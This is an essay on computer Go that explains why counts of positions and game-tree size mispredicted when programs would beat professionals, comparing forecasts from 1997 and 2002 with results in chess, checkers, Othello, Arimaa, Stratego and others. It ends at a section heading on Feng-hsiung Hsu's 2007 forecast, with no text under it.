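# Why brute-force complexity estimates mispredicted progress in computer Go

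## Go, and two ways of counting its size

Go is a two-player board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago and has over twenty million players today, most of them in East Asia. Computer scientists came to treat it as a standing challenge because Go programs stayed weak long after checkers and chess programs had caught up with the champions of those games. The usual explanation was that Go allows too many positions, and too many ways of continuing from each, for any computer to search them all. People who reasoned this way expected the best professionals to stay ahead of computers for decades or, in one 1997 forecast, for a hundred years. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, by four games to one.

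A forecast of that kind has several parts, and each can be wrong independently of the others. It starts with a count of what a machine would have to examine, adds a hardware trend, assumes a method of play, and then infers a level of skill from an amount of computation. Some forecasts of general AI since 2020 have the same structure. The count is the easiest part to check, and for Go it holds up well, but understanding it requires some knowledge of the game.

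### Rules, ranks and ratings

Black and White take turns placing a stone of their own colour on an empty point of a 19×19 grid, which has 361 points. Stones never move. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a string, and the empty points next to a string are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy string removes that string from the board. Under the rules that mathematicians prefer, no move may recreate an earlier position of the whole board, so a game cannot repeat itself forever. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores the points it occupies or surrounds, and White usually gets a few extra points for moving second.

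Learners and ordinary club players hold kyu grades, which count down from about 30 to 1 as they improve. Strong amateurs hold dan grades, which count up from 1 to about 7, and professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9. Among amateurs, a difference of one grade is worth about one handicap stone. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and commonly starts with two to nine stones already on the board. Handicaps let people measure programs against professionals long before any program could win an even game against them.

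Chess players and most people who write game programs use the Elo rating instead, in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. A player who leads by D points should score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, which is 0.76 for a lead of 200 points (about three wins in four) and 0.91 for a lead of 400. Elo ratings are based only on game results, so finding out how many points extra computing power adds takes experiments.

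### Positions and games

The state-space size of a game is the number of legal positions it can reach. Its game-tree size is the number of ways to play it out. The game tree is usually far larger, because players can reach the same position through many orders of moves. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 legal positions but 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares.

Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which gives an upper bound of 3^361, or about 1.7×10^172, positions. Many of these arrangements cannot occur because they contain a string without a liberty. On a 2×2 board, for example, there are 81 arrangements. Sixteen have no empty point, and in eight more a single stone is trapped between two enemy stones, so 57 are legal. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives the exact number of legal positions on the full board, which has 171 digits and is about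 2.08×10^170. Roughly 1.2% of all arrangements are therefore legal.

There are too many arrangements to check one at a time, so the program that counted the legal positions swept across the board point by point. It stored only the possible states of the frontier between the filled part of the board and the rest, along with the number of ways to reach each state. Even so, the last run took more than 250,000 processor-hours. Achim Flammenkamp had already estimated 2.089×10^170 by simulation, in an online discussion that began in 1992. His estimate is within half a percent of the exact answer, so the forecasters of the 1990s had a sound count of positions.

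The figure for chess was less settled. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put the number of positions at roughly 10^43, using a formula that keeps all 32 pieces on the board. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, thought that too low and guessed about 10^50. That guess was too high, since Tromp and Farnebäck give an upper bound of 4.5×10^46, which is less than half the number of legal positions on a 10×10 Go board.

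The game tree calls for a rougher method. One takes the branching factor, which is the average number of legal moves in a position, and raises it to the power of the length of a typical game in plies, a ply being one move by one player. Shannon reckoned that a white move and a black reply together offer about 10^3 possibilities and that a game lasts 40 such pairs, hence 10^120. With slightly different inputs Allis reached the figures that later writers repeat:

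| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Legal positions | at most 4.5×10^46 | 2.08×10^170 |
| Branching factor | 35 | 250 |
| Typical length in plies | 80 | 150 |
| Game-tree size | 35^80 ≈ 10^123 | 250^150 ≈ 10^360 |

The arithmetic is right, but the exponent for Go is sensitive to the assumed inputs. With 200 moves per position instead of 250, it drops to 345, and with games of 200 plies, it rises to 480. The two inputs are also slightly inconsistent. An empty board offers 361 moves and each stone removes about one, so the average over 150 plies should be nearer 286 than 250, and the total nearer 10^368. These differences don't affect the argument that the tree is too big to search.

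The figure of 10^360 covers only games of ordinary length. Tromp and Farnebäck prove that the number of possible games lies between 10^(10^48) and 10^(10^171) if players may go on for as long as they avoid repeating a position. This number has no bearing on how hard Go is to play well, which is one reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from any of these counts.

### How a program searches

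Forecasters had in mind a brute-force method, in which the program examines every legal continuation to a fixed depth, except those it can prove irrelevant. Shannon described the basic scheme, in which the program plays out all continuations for a set number of plies, scores each resulting position, and works backwards on the assumption that each side will pick what is best for itself. In his small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine final positions. Black's best replies limit the scores of White's three moves to +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

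Alpha-beta search, which came some years later, finds the same move with less work. After scoring White's first move at +1, the program turns to the second. It can drop that move as soon as it finds a black reply that brings White down to −7, because Black's remaining replies could only lower the score further and White already has a better move. If the program tries the right replies first, it looks at three positions after the first move and one after each of the others, for a total of five instead of nine. In general, with b moves per position and an even depth of d plies, the best case is 2×b^(d/2) − 1 positions instead of b^d. This is about the square root of the work, so the program can search about twice as deep with the same effort. If it tries the worst moves first it saves nothing, so programmers put great effort into guessing a good order.

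Chess programs play better when they search deeper. In 1982 the programmer Ken Thompson suggested that searching one more ply added about 200 Elo points. Allis, who recounts this, adds that researchers working on checkers later found that the gain per ply shrank as the search went deeper.

### Scoring a position

A search that stops before the end of the game needs an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without playing it out. Shannon proposed one for chess that fits on two lines. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king counts 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point, and each available move adds a tenth of a point. The score is White's total minus Black's.

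He presented this as an illustration and knew that the sum is meaningless in the middle of an exchange, when White may have just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back. Later programs addressed this by following captures to their end before counting. Hsu (1999) cites an early measurement in which this was equivalent to as many as four more plies of ordinary search, while increasing the number of positions only two to four times.

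Counting pieces works tolerably well in chess because a lead in material tends to last and to win the game. It is also enough to evaluate most positions quickly, because a brute-force search spends much of its time on absurd moves. By Hsu's figures, 60% to 90% of the positions in a typical 12-ply search are out of balance by more than a pawn, so finer judgements matter only in the rest.

A Go position is hard to evaluate by counting pieces. All stones are alike, and because the players alternate, both sides tend to have about the same number of them. The score depends on territory, and territory depends on which groups of stones will survive. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe because the attacker would have to fill both at once. A group that can never make two eyes is usually dead, even while it is still on the board, and the points around it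 belong to the opponent. Ten white stones inside a black area may therefore be lost, or they may survive and destroy Black's territory. To find out, a program has to search the fight to its end, and another fight nearby can change the result.

Mark Boon's Goliath, twice the world champion among Go programs, used rules of thumb to estimate whether groups under attack would survive. According to Allis, the strongest programs of the early 1990s still played at about 8 to 10 kyu, the level of a weak club player, and a beginner could overtake them after a few hundred games. He attributed this weakness to missing knowledge of patterns. Chess and checkers programs also lacked such knowledge, but deep search made up for this. It did not in Go, where the branching factor kept search shallow. The lack of a usable evaluation function is a separate difficulty that neither count of Go's size measures.

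### Solving, searching and winning

Solving a game means proving the result of perfect play. Allis distinguishes three degrees of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved when someone has proved the result from the starting position, perhaps without knowing how to achieve it. It is weakly solved when there is also a known practical strategy for securing this result from the start, and strongly solved when there is such a strategy for every legal position. Allis counts a game as solved if it is at least weakly solved. If perfect play leads to a draw, a program that has weakly solved the game need only draw, even when its opponent blunders badly.

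The number of positions and the size of the game tree limit brute-force attempts to find perfect play. A method that lists every position fails when there are too many to list, and in 1994 Allis put the limit at about 10^11. A method that searches to the end of the game must examine, even with perfect move ordering, about the square root of the game-tree size, which for Go is 10^180 positions. At 200 million positions a second, that takes about 10^164 years. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that Go under the basic repetition rule is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially as the board gets larger.

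Chess is out of reach by the same reasoning. Shannon estimated in 1950 that a machine checking one line of play per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years for its first move (his own numbers give about 10^106). He considered perfect chess impractical and merely legal chess trivial, so he aimed for a skilful game, comparable to that of a good human player. A program that plays this way searches to a depth its makers choose, so the amount of computation depends on the branching factor and that depth, not on the 10^120 possible games.

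IBM's Deep Blue used alpha-beta search to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997. Hsu, who designed its 480 special-purpose chips, gives its sustained speed as 200 million positions a second. At three minutes a move, it could search nearly 40 billion positions, enough for about 12 plies in every direction and up to 40 along forcing lines. The figures agree with the theory. Searching 12 plies without any shortcut would take 35^12, or 3×10^18, positions, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering would take 3.7 billion, about a tenth of the number Deep Blue searched.

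Hsu credits chess knowledge as well as speed for Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, though many people saw the match as a victory for speed. In 1996 an earlier version was level with Kasparov after four games, then lost the last two once he had found its weaknesses. For the rematch, the designers put chess knowledge ahead of speed and concentrated on an evaluation function they could adjust between games. In Go, a search of the same 40 billion positions would have reached a depth of seven or eight plies, and there was no comparable function to evaluate the positions at that depth.

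Beating the best humans does not require this kind of search. Go champions played without it, so if a count of 10^170 or 10^360 made strong play impossible, it would have been impossible for them too. They had learned from some thousands of games and applied what they learned to positions they had never seen. Shannon's table of piece values is a crude version of this. It scores all of the 10^46 or so chess positions with a handful of numbers, and would take no more computation per position if there were a billion times as many. For a method that generalises, the work lies in finding a good rule and running it. A bigger board may well require more examples and a more complex rule, but how much more depends on how regular good play is, which has to be found out by trying.

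## The 1997 forecast of a hundred years

On 29 July 1997, eleven weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, *The New York Times* ran an article by the science writer George Johnson on why computers would take much longer to master Go than chess. In the article's best-known remark, Piet Hut, a Princeton astrophysicist who was keen on Go, told Johnson that a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans at the game, "maybe even longer". In a 2016 retrospective, which the Deccan Herald reprinted, Johnson called this the prevailing wisdom of the time.

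The article also quoted David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest commercial programs. He dismissed brute-force search for Go altogether. The Ing foundation in Taiwan was offering NT$40 million, then about $1.4 million, for the first program to beat a top professional in a best-of-seven match. The Taipei Times (2006) noted that the offer lapsed unclaimed in 2000.

The arithmetic doesn't support the natural reading that the hundred-year forecast follows from the size of Go.

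### A year and a half per move

Johnson's article assumed 200 legal moves per position and a search 14 plies deep, which gives 200^14, or about 1.6×10^32, positions. Alpha-beta search cuts that to roughly 10^16 at best. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, a machine would need 5×10^7 seconds, or about a year and a half, for each move.

The newspaper later printed a correction about the word "ply". Reading the 14 as pairs of moves instead of single moves would give 10^32 positions even after pruning, and a wait of about 10^16 years.

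The calculation is sound, though it slightly favors the machine, because the exact best case for alpha-beta is about twice the square root, which gives four years. But it assumes the machine stays at its 1997 speed, which nobody expected. Johnson did not extend the calculation to faster machines. Cutting the time from a year and a half to three minutes requires a machine about 280,000 times faster, which is 18 doublings. If speed doubles every 18 to 24 months, the usual reading of Moore's law, that takes 27 to 36 years and ends between 2024 and 2033. Ten years after Johnson, Hsu, the designer of Deep Blue's chips, based a forecast on faster hardware and was optimistic.

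Harsher assumptions push the date back, but not far enough to match the forecast. The Ing contest allowed a program one hour for all its moves, according to Smart Games, the website of Fotland's company. In a game of 250 moves, that is about half a minute per move, which requires nearly three more doublings. A stronger objection is that a Go position takes longer to score than a chess position. Fotland (1993), in *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go*, reported that his program looked at fewer than 100 positions before choosing a move, while a chess program on a personal computer could look at 100,000. If this makes a Go machine a thousand times slower, it needs ten more doublings on top of the 18, and the date moves to between 2039 and 2053.

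A thousandfold increase in computer speed seemed more decisive in 1997 than it was. Furse (1997), a computer scientist at the University of Glamorgan, argued in a letter to *The Independent*, *After Deep Blue, now Go for it*, that brute force would fail at Go even on a computer 1,000 times faster. By Johnson's numbers, such a machine would still take 14 hours per move. But Moore's law delivers a thousandfold gain in only 15 to 20 years, and speeds would keep doubling after that.

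A full century would bring 50 to 67 doublings in computer speed. In Go each extra ply multiplies the work by about 14 (the square root of 200), so those doublings would add 13 to 17 plies to the depth Deep Blue could have reached. Hut's date therefore follows from the count only if championship play needs a brute-force search more than twenty plies deep, which may be true but can't be established by the count.

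Hardware did not improve faster than this schedule either. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) puts AlphaGo's processors at 100 times better than Deep Blue's, and their number at roughly 75 times as many. Together these give a factor of 7,500, or about 13 of the 18 doublings. The comparison is rough, because Deep Blue's special-purpose chess chips have no real counterpart in AlphaGo. By this estimate, Johnson's 14-ply search would still have needed nearly two hours a move in 2016.

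### Thirty thousand years

The *Times* returned to the subject on 1 August 2002, in an article by Katie Hafner. Its main figure was that a computer would take about 30,000 years to look as far ahead in Go as Deep Blue could in chess in three seconds. Readers quoted the figure in mykej's *NYT Story On Go Programs And AI*, a Slashdot discussion.

Taken literally, this estimate requires a machine 3×10^11 times faster. That is about 38 doublings, which would take 57 to 76 years at 18 to 24 months per doubling. This is far longer than a year and a half, but still less than a century.

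The figure also seems to leave out pruning. According to one of the Slashdot readers, the article gave Go about 240 moves per position. If one takes 35 for chess and compares the full trees, the same search is (240/35)^d times as large in Go at a depth of d plies. Three seconds of chess then become 7,000 years of Go at 13 plies and 48,000 years at 14, and the published figure lies between the two. A chess program prunes, however, and a Go program can too. With ideal pruning on both sides the ratio shrinks to its square root, and 30,000 years becomes about 20 days. (Thirteen or fourteen plies is also more than Deep Blue could search in three seconds, since it needed three minutes for about 12.)

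| Assumption | Speed-up needed | Doublings | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 count, three minutes a move | 280,000 | 18 | 27–36 | 2024–2033 |
| The same, half a minute a move | 1.7 million | 21 | 31–41 | 2028–2038 |
| 1997 count, three minutes, scoring 1,000 times slower | 280 million | 28 | 42–56 | 2039–2053 |
| 2002 figure as published | 3×10^11 | 38 | 57–76 | 2059–2078 |
| 2002 figure with pruning | 560,000 | 19 | 29–38 | 2031–2040 |

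Hafner saw a deeper problem than the 30,000 years, which was that Go programs could not evaluate positions quickly, or even correctly. If processing power were the only obstacle, Hafner wrote, a solution would be just a matter of time. Johnson had similarly argued in 1997 that searching deeper would not help a program that could not tell a good position from a bad one.

### Why speed would not have been enough

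This was the best argument in the two articles. Fotland had already made it in 1993, when he warned that a Go program that misreads a single fight gets the whole score badly wrong.

The programs were still making such errors years later, even in finished games. computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships* describes a game in which Many Faces' on-screen estimate put it about 5 points ahead of its rival, Go4++. Both sides passed, and Go4++ turned out to have won by 9. No search was left to do by then, so a faster processor would not have helped.

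In principle, a deep enough search makes up for a poor evaluation by reaching positions where the fight is over. Fotland's paper uses the ladder to show how deep that can be. In a ladder, one player chases a string of stones diagonally across the board, and each side has only one sensible reply at every step. Even a beginner can read one 60 moves ahead. A machine that examined every legal alternative would face 200^30, or about 10^69, positions after perfect pruning. Searching them in three minutes would take about 194 doublings of Deep Blue's speed, or 290 to 390 years of progress.

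The same count gives 30 years or 300, depending on how deep one thinks the search must go. The beginner manages the ladder by ignoring nearly every legal move, and a program can do the same if someone finds a way to tell it which moves to ignore. The evaluation argument correctly implied that a strong program would need a method other than brute force, but it was no basis for predicting when someone would find one.

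### The novice who could beat the programs

Hut based his forecast on how easily people could beat existing programs, not on the number of positions. He told Johnson that a reasonably intelligent person who learned Go could beat every one of them within a few months, and added, "You don't have to be a Kasparov."

This was about right as a description of the programs. Many Faces held a rank of 13 kyu in the United States in 1993. In August 1998 it received 29 handicap stones in a game at the US Go Congress, far beyond the usual maximum of nine. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* reviews the moves and finds most of the program's play reasonable, with just enough mistakes for White to win anyway.

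Hut's "few months" may have slightly underrated the best programs. *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* (1998), a press page on computer-go.info, carries a report from Chen Zhixing, a retired chemistry professor who wrote HandTalk, the champion program of the mid-1990s. A girl of ten lost an even game to HandTalk by 6.5 points in 1997. In 1998, by then a 1-dan, she lost to its successor by 8.5. Chen still saw the contrast between people and programs much as Hut did. He attributed the result to her weak reading of life and death, and thought she might be a slow learner, since children generally improve faster than Go software does.

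How quickly a novice overtakes the programs measures how weak they are, but a forecast of a hundred years also needs a rate of improvement. The Ing contest supplied one. Besides the grand prize, it offered smaller prizes for programs that beat three local youth champions, typically strong amateurs aged about twelve, with a head start of a set number of moves. Goliath won the prize for sixteen moves in 1991. HandTalk won those for fourteen and twelve in 1995 and for ten in 1997. Extrapolating that rate of six moves in six years would have suggested an even game against the children in about 2007, and against top professionals some years after that.

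Such a line would have been too optimistic. No program ever won the prize for eight moves, and in 2000 the winning program, Wulu, lost all three of its games at nine stones. But that stall came after Hut's remark, so it can't have been the basis for it. In 1998 the same press page carried a more modest forecast, which proved correct, that programs had little prospect of winning the grand prize for at least ten years.

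Hut's observation also counts against the idea that the size of the game was the obstacle. If an ordinary person can learn to beat the programs in a few months, the programs lacked a way of learning.

Fotland told Hafner in 2002 that in the long run a strong program would have to learn from its own mistakes, and that nobody yet knew how to make one do so. Michael Reiss, who wrote Go4++, had an idea for a program that would learn by analysing professional games, but he was not pursuing it because it would have taken too much time from updating his existing program. He still thought a program was unlikely to beat a strong human any time soon. AlphaGo later learned in both ways, first from records of human games and then from games against itself.

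### Other dates and later verdicts

Some people doubted that Go needed a new approach. ChessBase's *Forget chess* (2002) reprinted parts of Hafner's article with comments from the chess-software company's staff, who thought a brute-force solution was far more likely to come first. They pointed out that chess programmers had also tried to imitate human judgement and had ended up with brute force each time. This was a reasonable inference from one game, but it failed for Go. A Slashdot reader argued that people had said the same things about chess 25 years earlier. Go had received only a fraction of the effort spent on chess, the reader added, and nobody could know which game was harder until it had received as much.

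David Levy, a Scottish chess champion who became a writer on computer games, had a better forecasting record than most. In 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and he won. He later predicted that 1997 would be the first year in which a program won a match against a reigning world champion. He also correctly predicted that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. After that, he often said that Go programs would reach the world champion's level in about 2035.

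Levy gave two reasons for that date in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, written a month before AlphaGo met Lee Sedol. Go has 361 first moves against 20 in chess, and strong Go players cannot say why a move is good. They speak of "better shape", which a programmer can't turn into code. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had also told Hafner in 2002 that players could not explain their moves. They were right, but this difficulty delays a program only if programmers have to code the knowledge from experts' explanations. AlphaGo learned from the moves themselves, which strong players had been recording all along. Levy attributed his mistake to not having allowed for Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, deciding to work on Go.

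"I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," Hut wrote to Johnson after the match. In a 2016 article, Johnson still maintained that speed alone was not nearly enough for Go. The game also required something closer to human intuition, which had seemed "crucial and very far away" but was nearer than expected.

By 2016 Johnson had given up another of his 1997 claims, that the defeat of a Go champion would be a sign of artificial intelligence becoming "as good as the real thing", because AlphaGo had needed millions of examples and could play only Go. The earlier belief may explain the forecast of a hundred years. If a program needed something like a human mind to play Go well, a forecast for Go would also be a forecast for human-level AI, and a century would not seem a strange guess.

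## Complexity tables of 1994 and 2002, tested on other games

Researchers who compared many games used the counts more cautiously than the newspapers did. The usual references are Allis's 1994 thesis and a 2002 survey, *Games Solved: Now and in the Future*, by van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck. Both rank Go as the largest game they cover and predict that Go programs will stay at amateur level for about a decade. Allis, though, did not attribute the programs' weakness to the size of the game.

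### What the measures were for

In his last chapter, Allis asks which of fifteen games will "survive" the computer, and describes each by four properties, of which size is only one. Another is whether the players can see everything, as in chess, or not, as in bridge. The third is convergence. In a converging game such as checkers, captures reduce the number of possible positions as play goes on, so a program can work backwards from the end and store the result of every late position. The fourth is sudden death, meaning that a pattern such as five in a row ends the game at once, which can let a program skip most of the search tree.

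He used both counts to judge how hard a game is to solve. His strict definition of the tree's size used the depth of the shallowest full search that settles the result. Nobody knows that depth until someone has solved the game, so he used the average length of tournament games instead.

The 2002 survey sorted games into four groups by the same two measures, number of positions and tree size. If both are small, any method will solve the game. If there are few positions but a large tree, only brute force might work. If there are many positions but a small tree, only methods based on knowledge of the game might work. If both are large, no method will. In *Games solved*, a lecture on the survey, Tsan-sheng Hsu (2013; not the Hsu who designed Deep Blue's chips) says the survey's main conclusion is that tree size matters more than the number of positions for solving a game.

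Allis argued that Go and bridge programs were held back by their inability to gain experience. His thesis also describes Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which had learned backgammon by playing 1.5 million games against itself and played close to world-champion level. Allis concluded that its neural network captured the patterns of backgammon as well as the strongest human players did, but he did not predict that learning from self-play would solve the problem he had identified in Go.

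### The forecasts for 2000 and 2010

In 1990 Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg predicted how well programs would play each game in 2000, on a scale of amateur, grand master, world champion, over champion and solved. Go was the only game they placed at amateur level. When Allis reprinted the list in 1994, he added that any dan rating by 2000, even an amateur one, would be "above our current expectations". He thought people would stay ahead in bridge and Go for at least another decade, "if not for much longer".

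The 2002 survey made similar predictions for 2010, which Tsan-sheng Hsu reproduces. It again put full-board Go at amateur level, but predicted that programs would equal the world champion on a 9×9 board. It also predicted that programs would play shogi (Japanese chess) at grand-master level, and that awari (an African game of sowing seeds), checkers and Othello would be solved.

Both forecasts for full-board Go were right. Around 2001, the makers of the best programs claimed strengths of up to 3 kyu, but most experts rated the programs closer to 8 kyu. According to Tsan-sheng Hsu, the best program of 2010 was an amateur 1-dan. Neither list included a date for beating the Go champion, so AlphaGo's victory in 2016 doesn't contradict either one. The second list was most clearly wrong about Othello, which nobody solved until 2023.

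### Eight games compared

Other people did use the counts to predict playing strength, and a comparison across games can test whether the counts predict it well. The table's sizes for checkers, Othello and shogi come from Tsan-sheng Hsu's lecture. Its game-tree sizes for poker and Stratego come from *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022).

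| Game | Positions | Game tree | Branching factor | Program first beat the best humans | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10^21 | 10^31 | 3 | 1994 | 2007 |
| Othello | 10^28 | 10^58 | 10 | 1997 | 2023 |
| Chess | under 10^47 | 10^123 | 35 | 1997 | no |
| No-limit hold'em, two players | – | 10^164 | up to thousands | 2017 | no |
| Shogi | 10^71 | 10^226 | 80–120 | 2017 | no |
| Go | 10^170 | 10^360 | 250 | 2016 | no |
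| Arimaa | 10^43 | 10^400 | 17,000 | 2015 | no |
| Stratego | 10^115 | 10^535 | about 20 | 2025 | no |

Larger games tended to fall to computers later. The rank correlation between tree size and date is 0.77, where 1 means that two orderings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. Without poker, the correlation with date is 0.83 for the number of positions and 0.47 for the branching factor. But nearly all of the strength of these correlations comes from the gap between the three games that fell in the 1990s and the five that fell later. Among those five, the correlation between tree size and date is 0.05. Poker, shogi, Go and Arimaa all fell between 2015 and 2017, although their trees range from 10^164 to 10^400.

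Ranking games by complexity also doesn't predict how fast computers will progress from one to the next. A forecaster in 1997 could have drawn a line through checkers in 1994 and chess in 1997, with complexity rising by about 31 powers of ten a year. That line reaches Go in 2005 and Stratego in 2010, which is 11 and 15 years too early. The hundred-year forecast for Go made in 1997 was too pessimistic by about 80 years.

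The dates when programs beat human champions depend on who was trying to beat them. An Othello program won a game against the reigning world champion in 1980, but the decisive match did not take place until 1997, when Michael Buro's Logistello won 6–0. In checkers, the champion, Marion Tinsley, drew six games with the program Chinook in their 1994 match, then resigned it, citing his health.

Allis thought Chinese chess programs lagged behind chess programs mainly because fewer people worked on them. With eight games and such uneven effort, the table can show that a game's size doesn't determine when programs master it, but not that size has no effect.

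One experiment used roughly the same effort for each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), from DeepMind, describes AlphaZero, which started from random play, given only the rules. It reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours each, although Go's game tree is 10^237 times as large as that of chess.

Poker shows that the size of a game's tree can be a poor measure of its difficulty. Much of the 10^164 comes from counting every possible bet as a separate move, even though a bet of 1,001 chips hardly differs from one of 1,000. Programs can consider a few sizes and treat the rest as similar.

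### Arimaa, a game designed to resist search

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed Arimaa after Deep Blue's victory to be easy for people and hard for computers. It uses a chess set. Each side first arranges its 16 pieces on its two nearest rows, in any of 64,864,800 ways, which makes a library of memorised openings nearly useless. A turn consists of up to four steps, which the player may divide among several pieces. An average position offers about 17,000 different turns, about 70 times as many as in Go. Alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering would need to examine about 600 million positions to look four turns ahead.

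Syed offered a prize of $10,000 for a program that could beat the best human players on ordinary hardware by 2020. David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, wrote the program that lost the first match, in 2004. Human players won every year until 2015, when David Wu's program Sharp won seven of nine games against three strong players.

Sharp still used alpha-beta search. It had learned from strong players' games which turns they tend to choose, so it could examine those first and drop most of the other turns counted in the branching factor. Arimaa also has no more positions than chess. Captured pieces never return, so counting material gives a program a reasonable start on evaluation.

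Arimaa's branching factor of 17,000 also depends on what counts as a move. If each step is a move, the branching factor drops to roughly 11 to 25, and the game becomes about four times as long. The high branching factor probably did help human players for eleven years, but few programmers worked on Arimaa then, and the record doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

### Stratego, where the tree is larger than Go's

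In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the enemy's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. Perolat and colleagues put the game tree at 10^535, which is 10^175 times the size of Go's. Stratego's tree is larger because its games are longer. Each position offers about 20 moves, less than a tenth as many as in Go, so a tree of that size implies games of some 400 plies.

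In Stratego, the hidden pieces cause more difficulty than the size of the game tree. One side can arrange its pieces in 40!/(8!×6!×5!×(4!)^3×3!×2!), or about 1.4×10^33, ways. (Perolat and colleagues give 10^66 for each player, which is the figure for both sides together.) In Texas hold'em, an opponent can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards. The best poker methods track every hand an opponent might have, and the computation they need grows with the number of possible hands, so they were no use in Stratego.

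DeepMind's DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues introduced in 2022, did not use search. It learned by playing itself, which is unstable in games with hidden information. As in rock-paper-scissors, every strategy may lose to another, so learning can cycle between strategies without settling. To prevent this, DeepNash adjusts the reward to discourage departures from a reference strategy. Once learning settles, the result becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In an idealised form, this method provably approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site, and placed third on its all-time list.

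The best human players stayed ahead until 2025, when the program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the program. Ataraxos does search. One network predicts what the hidden pieces might be, and the program plays out its candidate moves against a sample of those predictions instead of all 10^33 arrangements.

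Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas Sokota and colleagues put the computing cost of earlier industrial work on Stratego in the millions. Stratego's tree was the same size in 2022 and 2025, so it can't explain the difference in cost. The same techniques produced the first program to beat top players at Barrage Stratego, which has only eight pieces a side, so programs did not beat top players any earlier at the smaller game.

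Another result supports the same conclusion. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information and a very large number of possible actions. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

Van den Herik, the lead author of the 2002 survey, came to a similar view of Go. In *Computer chess* (2018), he blamed the slow early progress on the problem of evaluating positions correctly and rejected the common view that the game's size was the obstacle.

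### Where the counts do predict: solving

The number of positions works well for predicting which games a computer can solve by listing every position, which is how Allis used it. In 1994 he put the limit at 10^11 positions and named awari, with about 10^12, as the next game to be solved. Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, records that Romein and Bal solved it in 2002 by working out all 889,063,398,406 positions on 144 processors. In 2014 Geoffrey Irving solved Pentago, which has 3×10^15 positions, the same way.

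The number of positions that could be listed grew by a factor of 30,000 in the twenty years between Allis's limit and Pentago, doubling every 16 months. Forecasting when all of a game's positions can be listed requires little more than a count of them and a hardware trend. At that pace, listing every chess position would take until about 2150, and listing every Go position until about 2700. The date for Go is only arithmetic, since no physical memory could hold 10^170 entries.

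Prediction is less reliable for methods that avoid listing everything. Heule and Rothkrantz, in *Solving games*, criticised the 2002 scheme on this ground. Qubic, a four-by-four-by-four form of tic-tac-toe, has about 10^30 positions, yet Oren Patashnik solved it in 1980, more than twenty years before anyone solved awari. His solution needed only 2,929 stored positions. Go-moku, or five in a row, has more positions than chess by a factor of more than 10^50, and Allis solved it with 138,790. (He gives its size as 10^105, though his formula, 3^225, comes to 10^107.)

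Sudden death explains both results. A player with four in a row threatens to win at once, so the opponent has only one sensible reply. A proof made of such threats needs to cover only a tiny part of the game tree. Heule and Rothkrantz therefore proposed judging a game by the size of the smallest proof that known methods can find. This is a better measure, but that size is hard to know in advance.

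Othello has no such shortcut, and forecasters erred in both directions. Allis doubted that anyone would solve it in the coming decades without discovering new structure in the game, while the 2002 survey predicted a solution by 2010. Hiroki Takizawa showed in 2023 that perfect play leads to a draw. The proof searched about 10^18 positions, far fewer than the 10^29 estimated from the square root of the game-tree size. A strong evaluation function helped by identifying 2,587 early positions that would be enough to prove the draw.

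Small Go boards have been solved in order of their position counts, but the counts don't predict which games are solved first when Go is compared with other games. Van der Werf and colleagues solved the 5×5 board, which has about 4×10^11 legal positions, in 2003, and showed that Black wins the whole board. In 2009 van der Werf and Winands published results for larger rectangular boards, up to 5×6. The 6×6 board has about 6×10^16 positions, and Müller still listed it as unsolved in November 2023, although checkers and Othello, which have far more positions, had already been solved. An Othello game lasts at most 60 moves, whereas captures in Go reopen points, so a line of play can have more moves than the board has points.

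By then programs had been beating the best professionals on the full 19×19 board for more than six years. Müller explains why neural networks have helped much more with playing than with solving. A player can search a narrow tree and ignore moves that look bad for either side. A solver can choose one good move for the side it expects to win, but it has to refute every legal reply, even those no opponent would play. Evaluating positions with a network is also slow, which matters more when a solver has so many to evaluate. Researchers have begun to train networks to estimate how much work a proof will take, so that a solver can start with the line that needs the least. With this method, Wu and colleagues have solved some openings of a simplified Go in which one side only has to keep a single group alive.

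## Feng-hsiung Hsu's 2007 forecast from faster hardware

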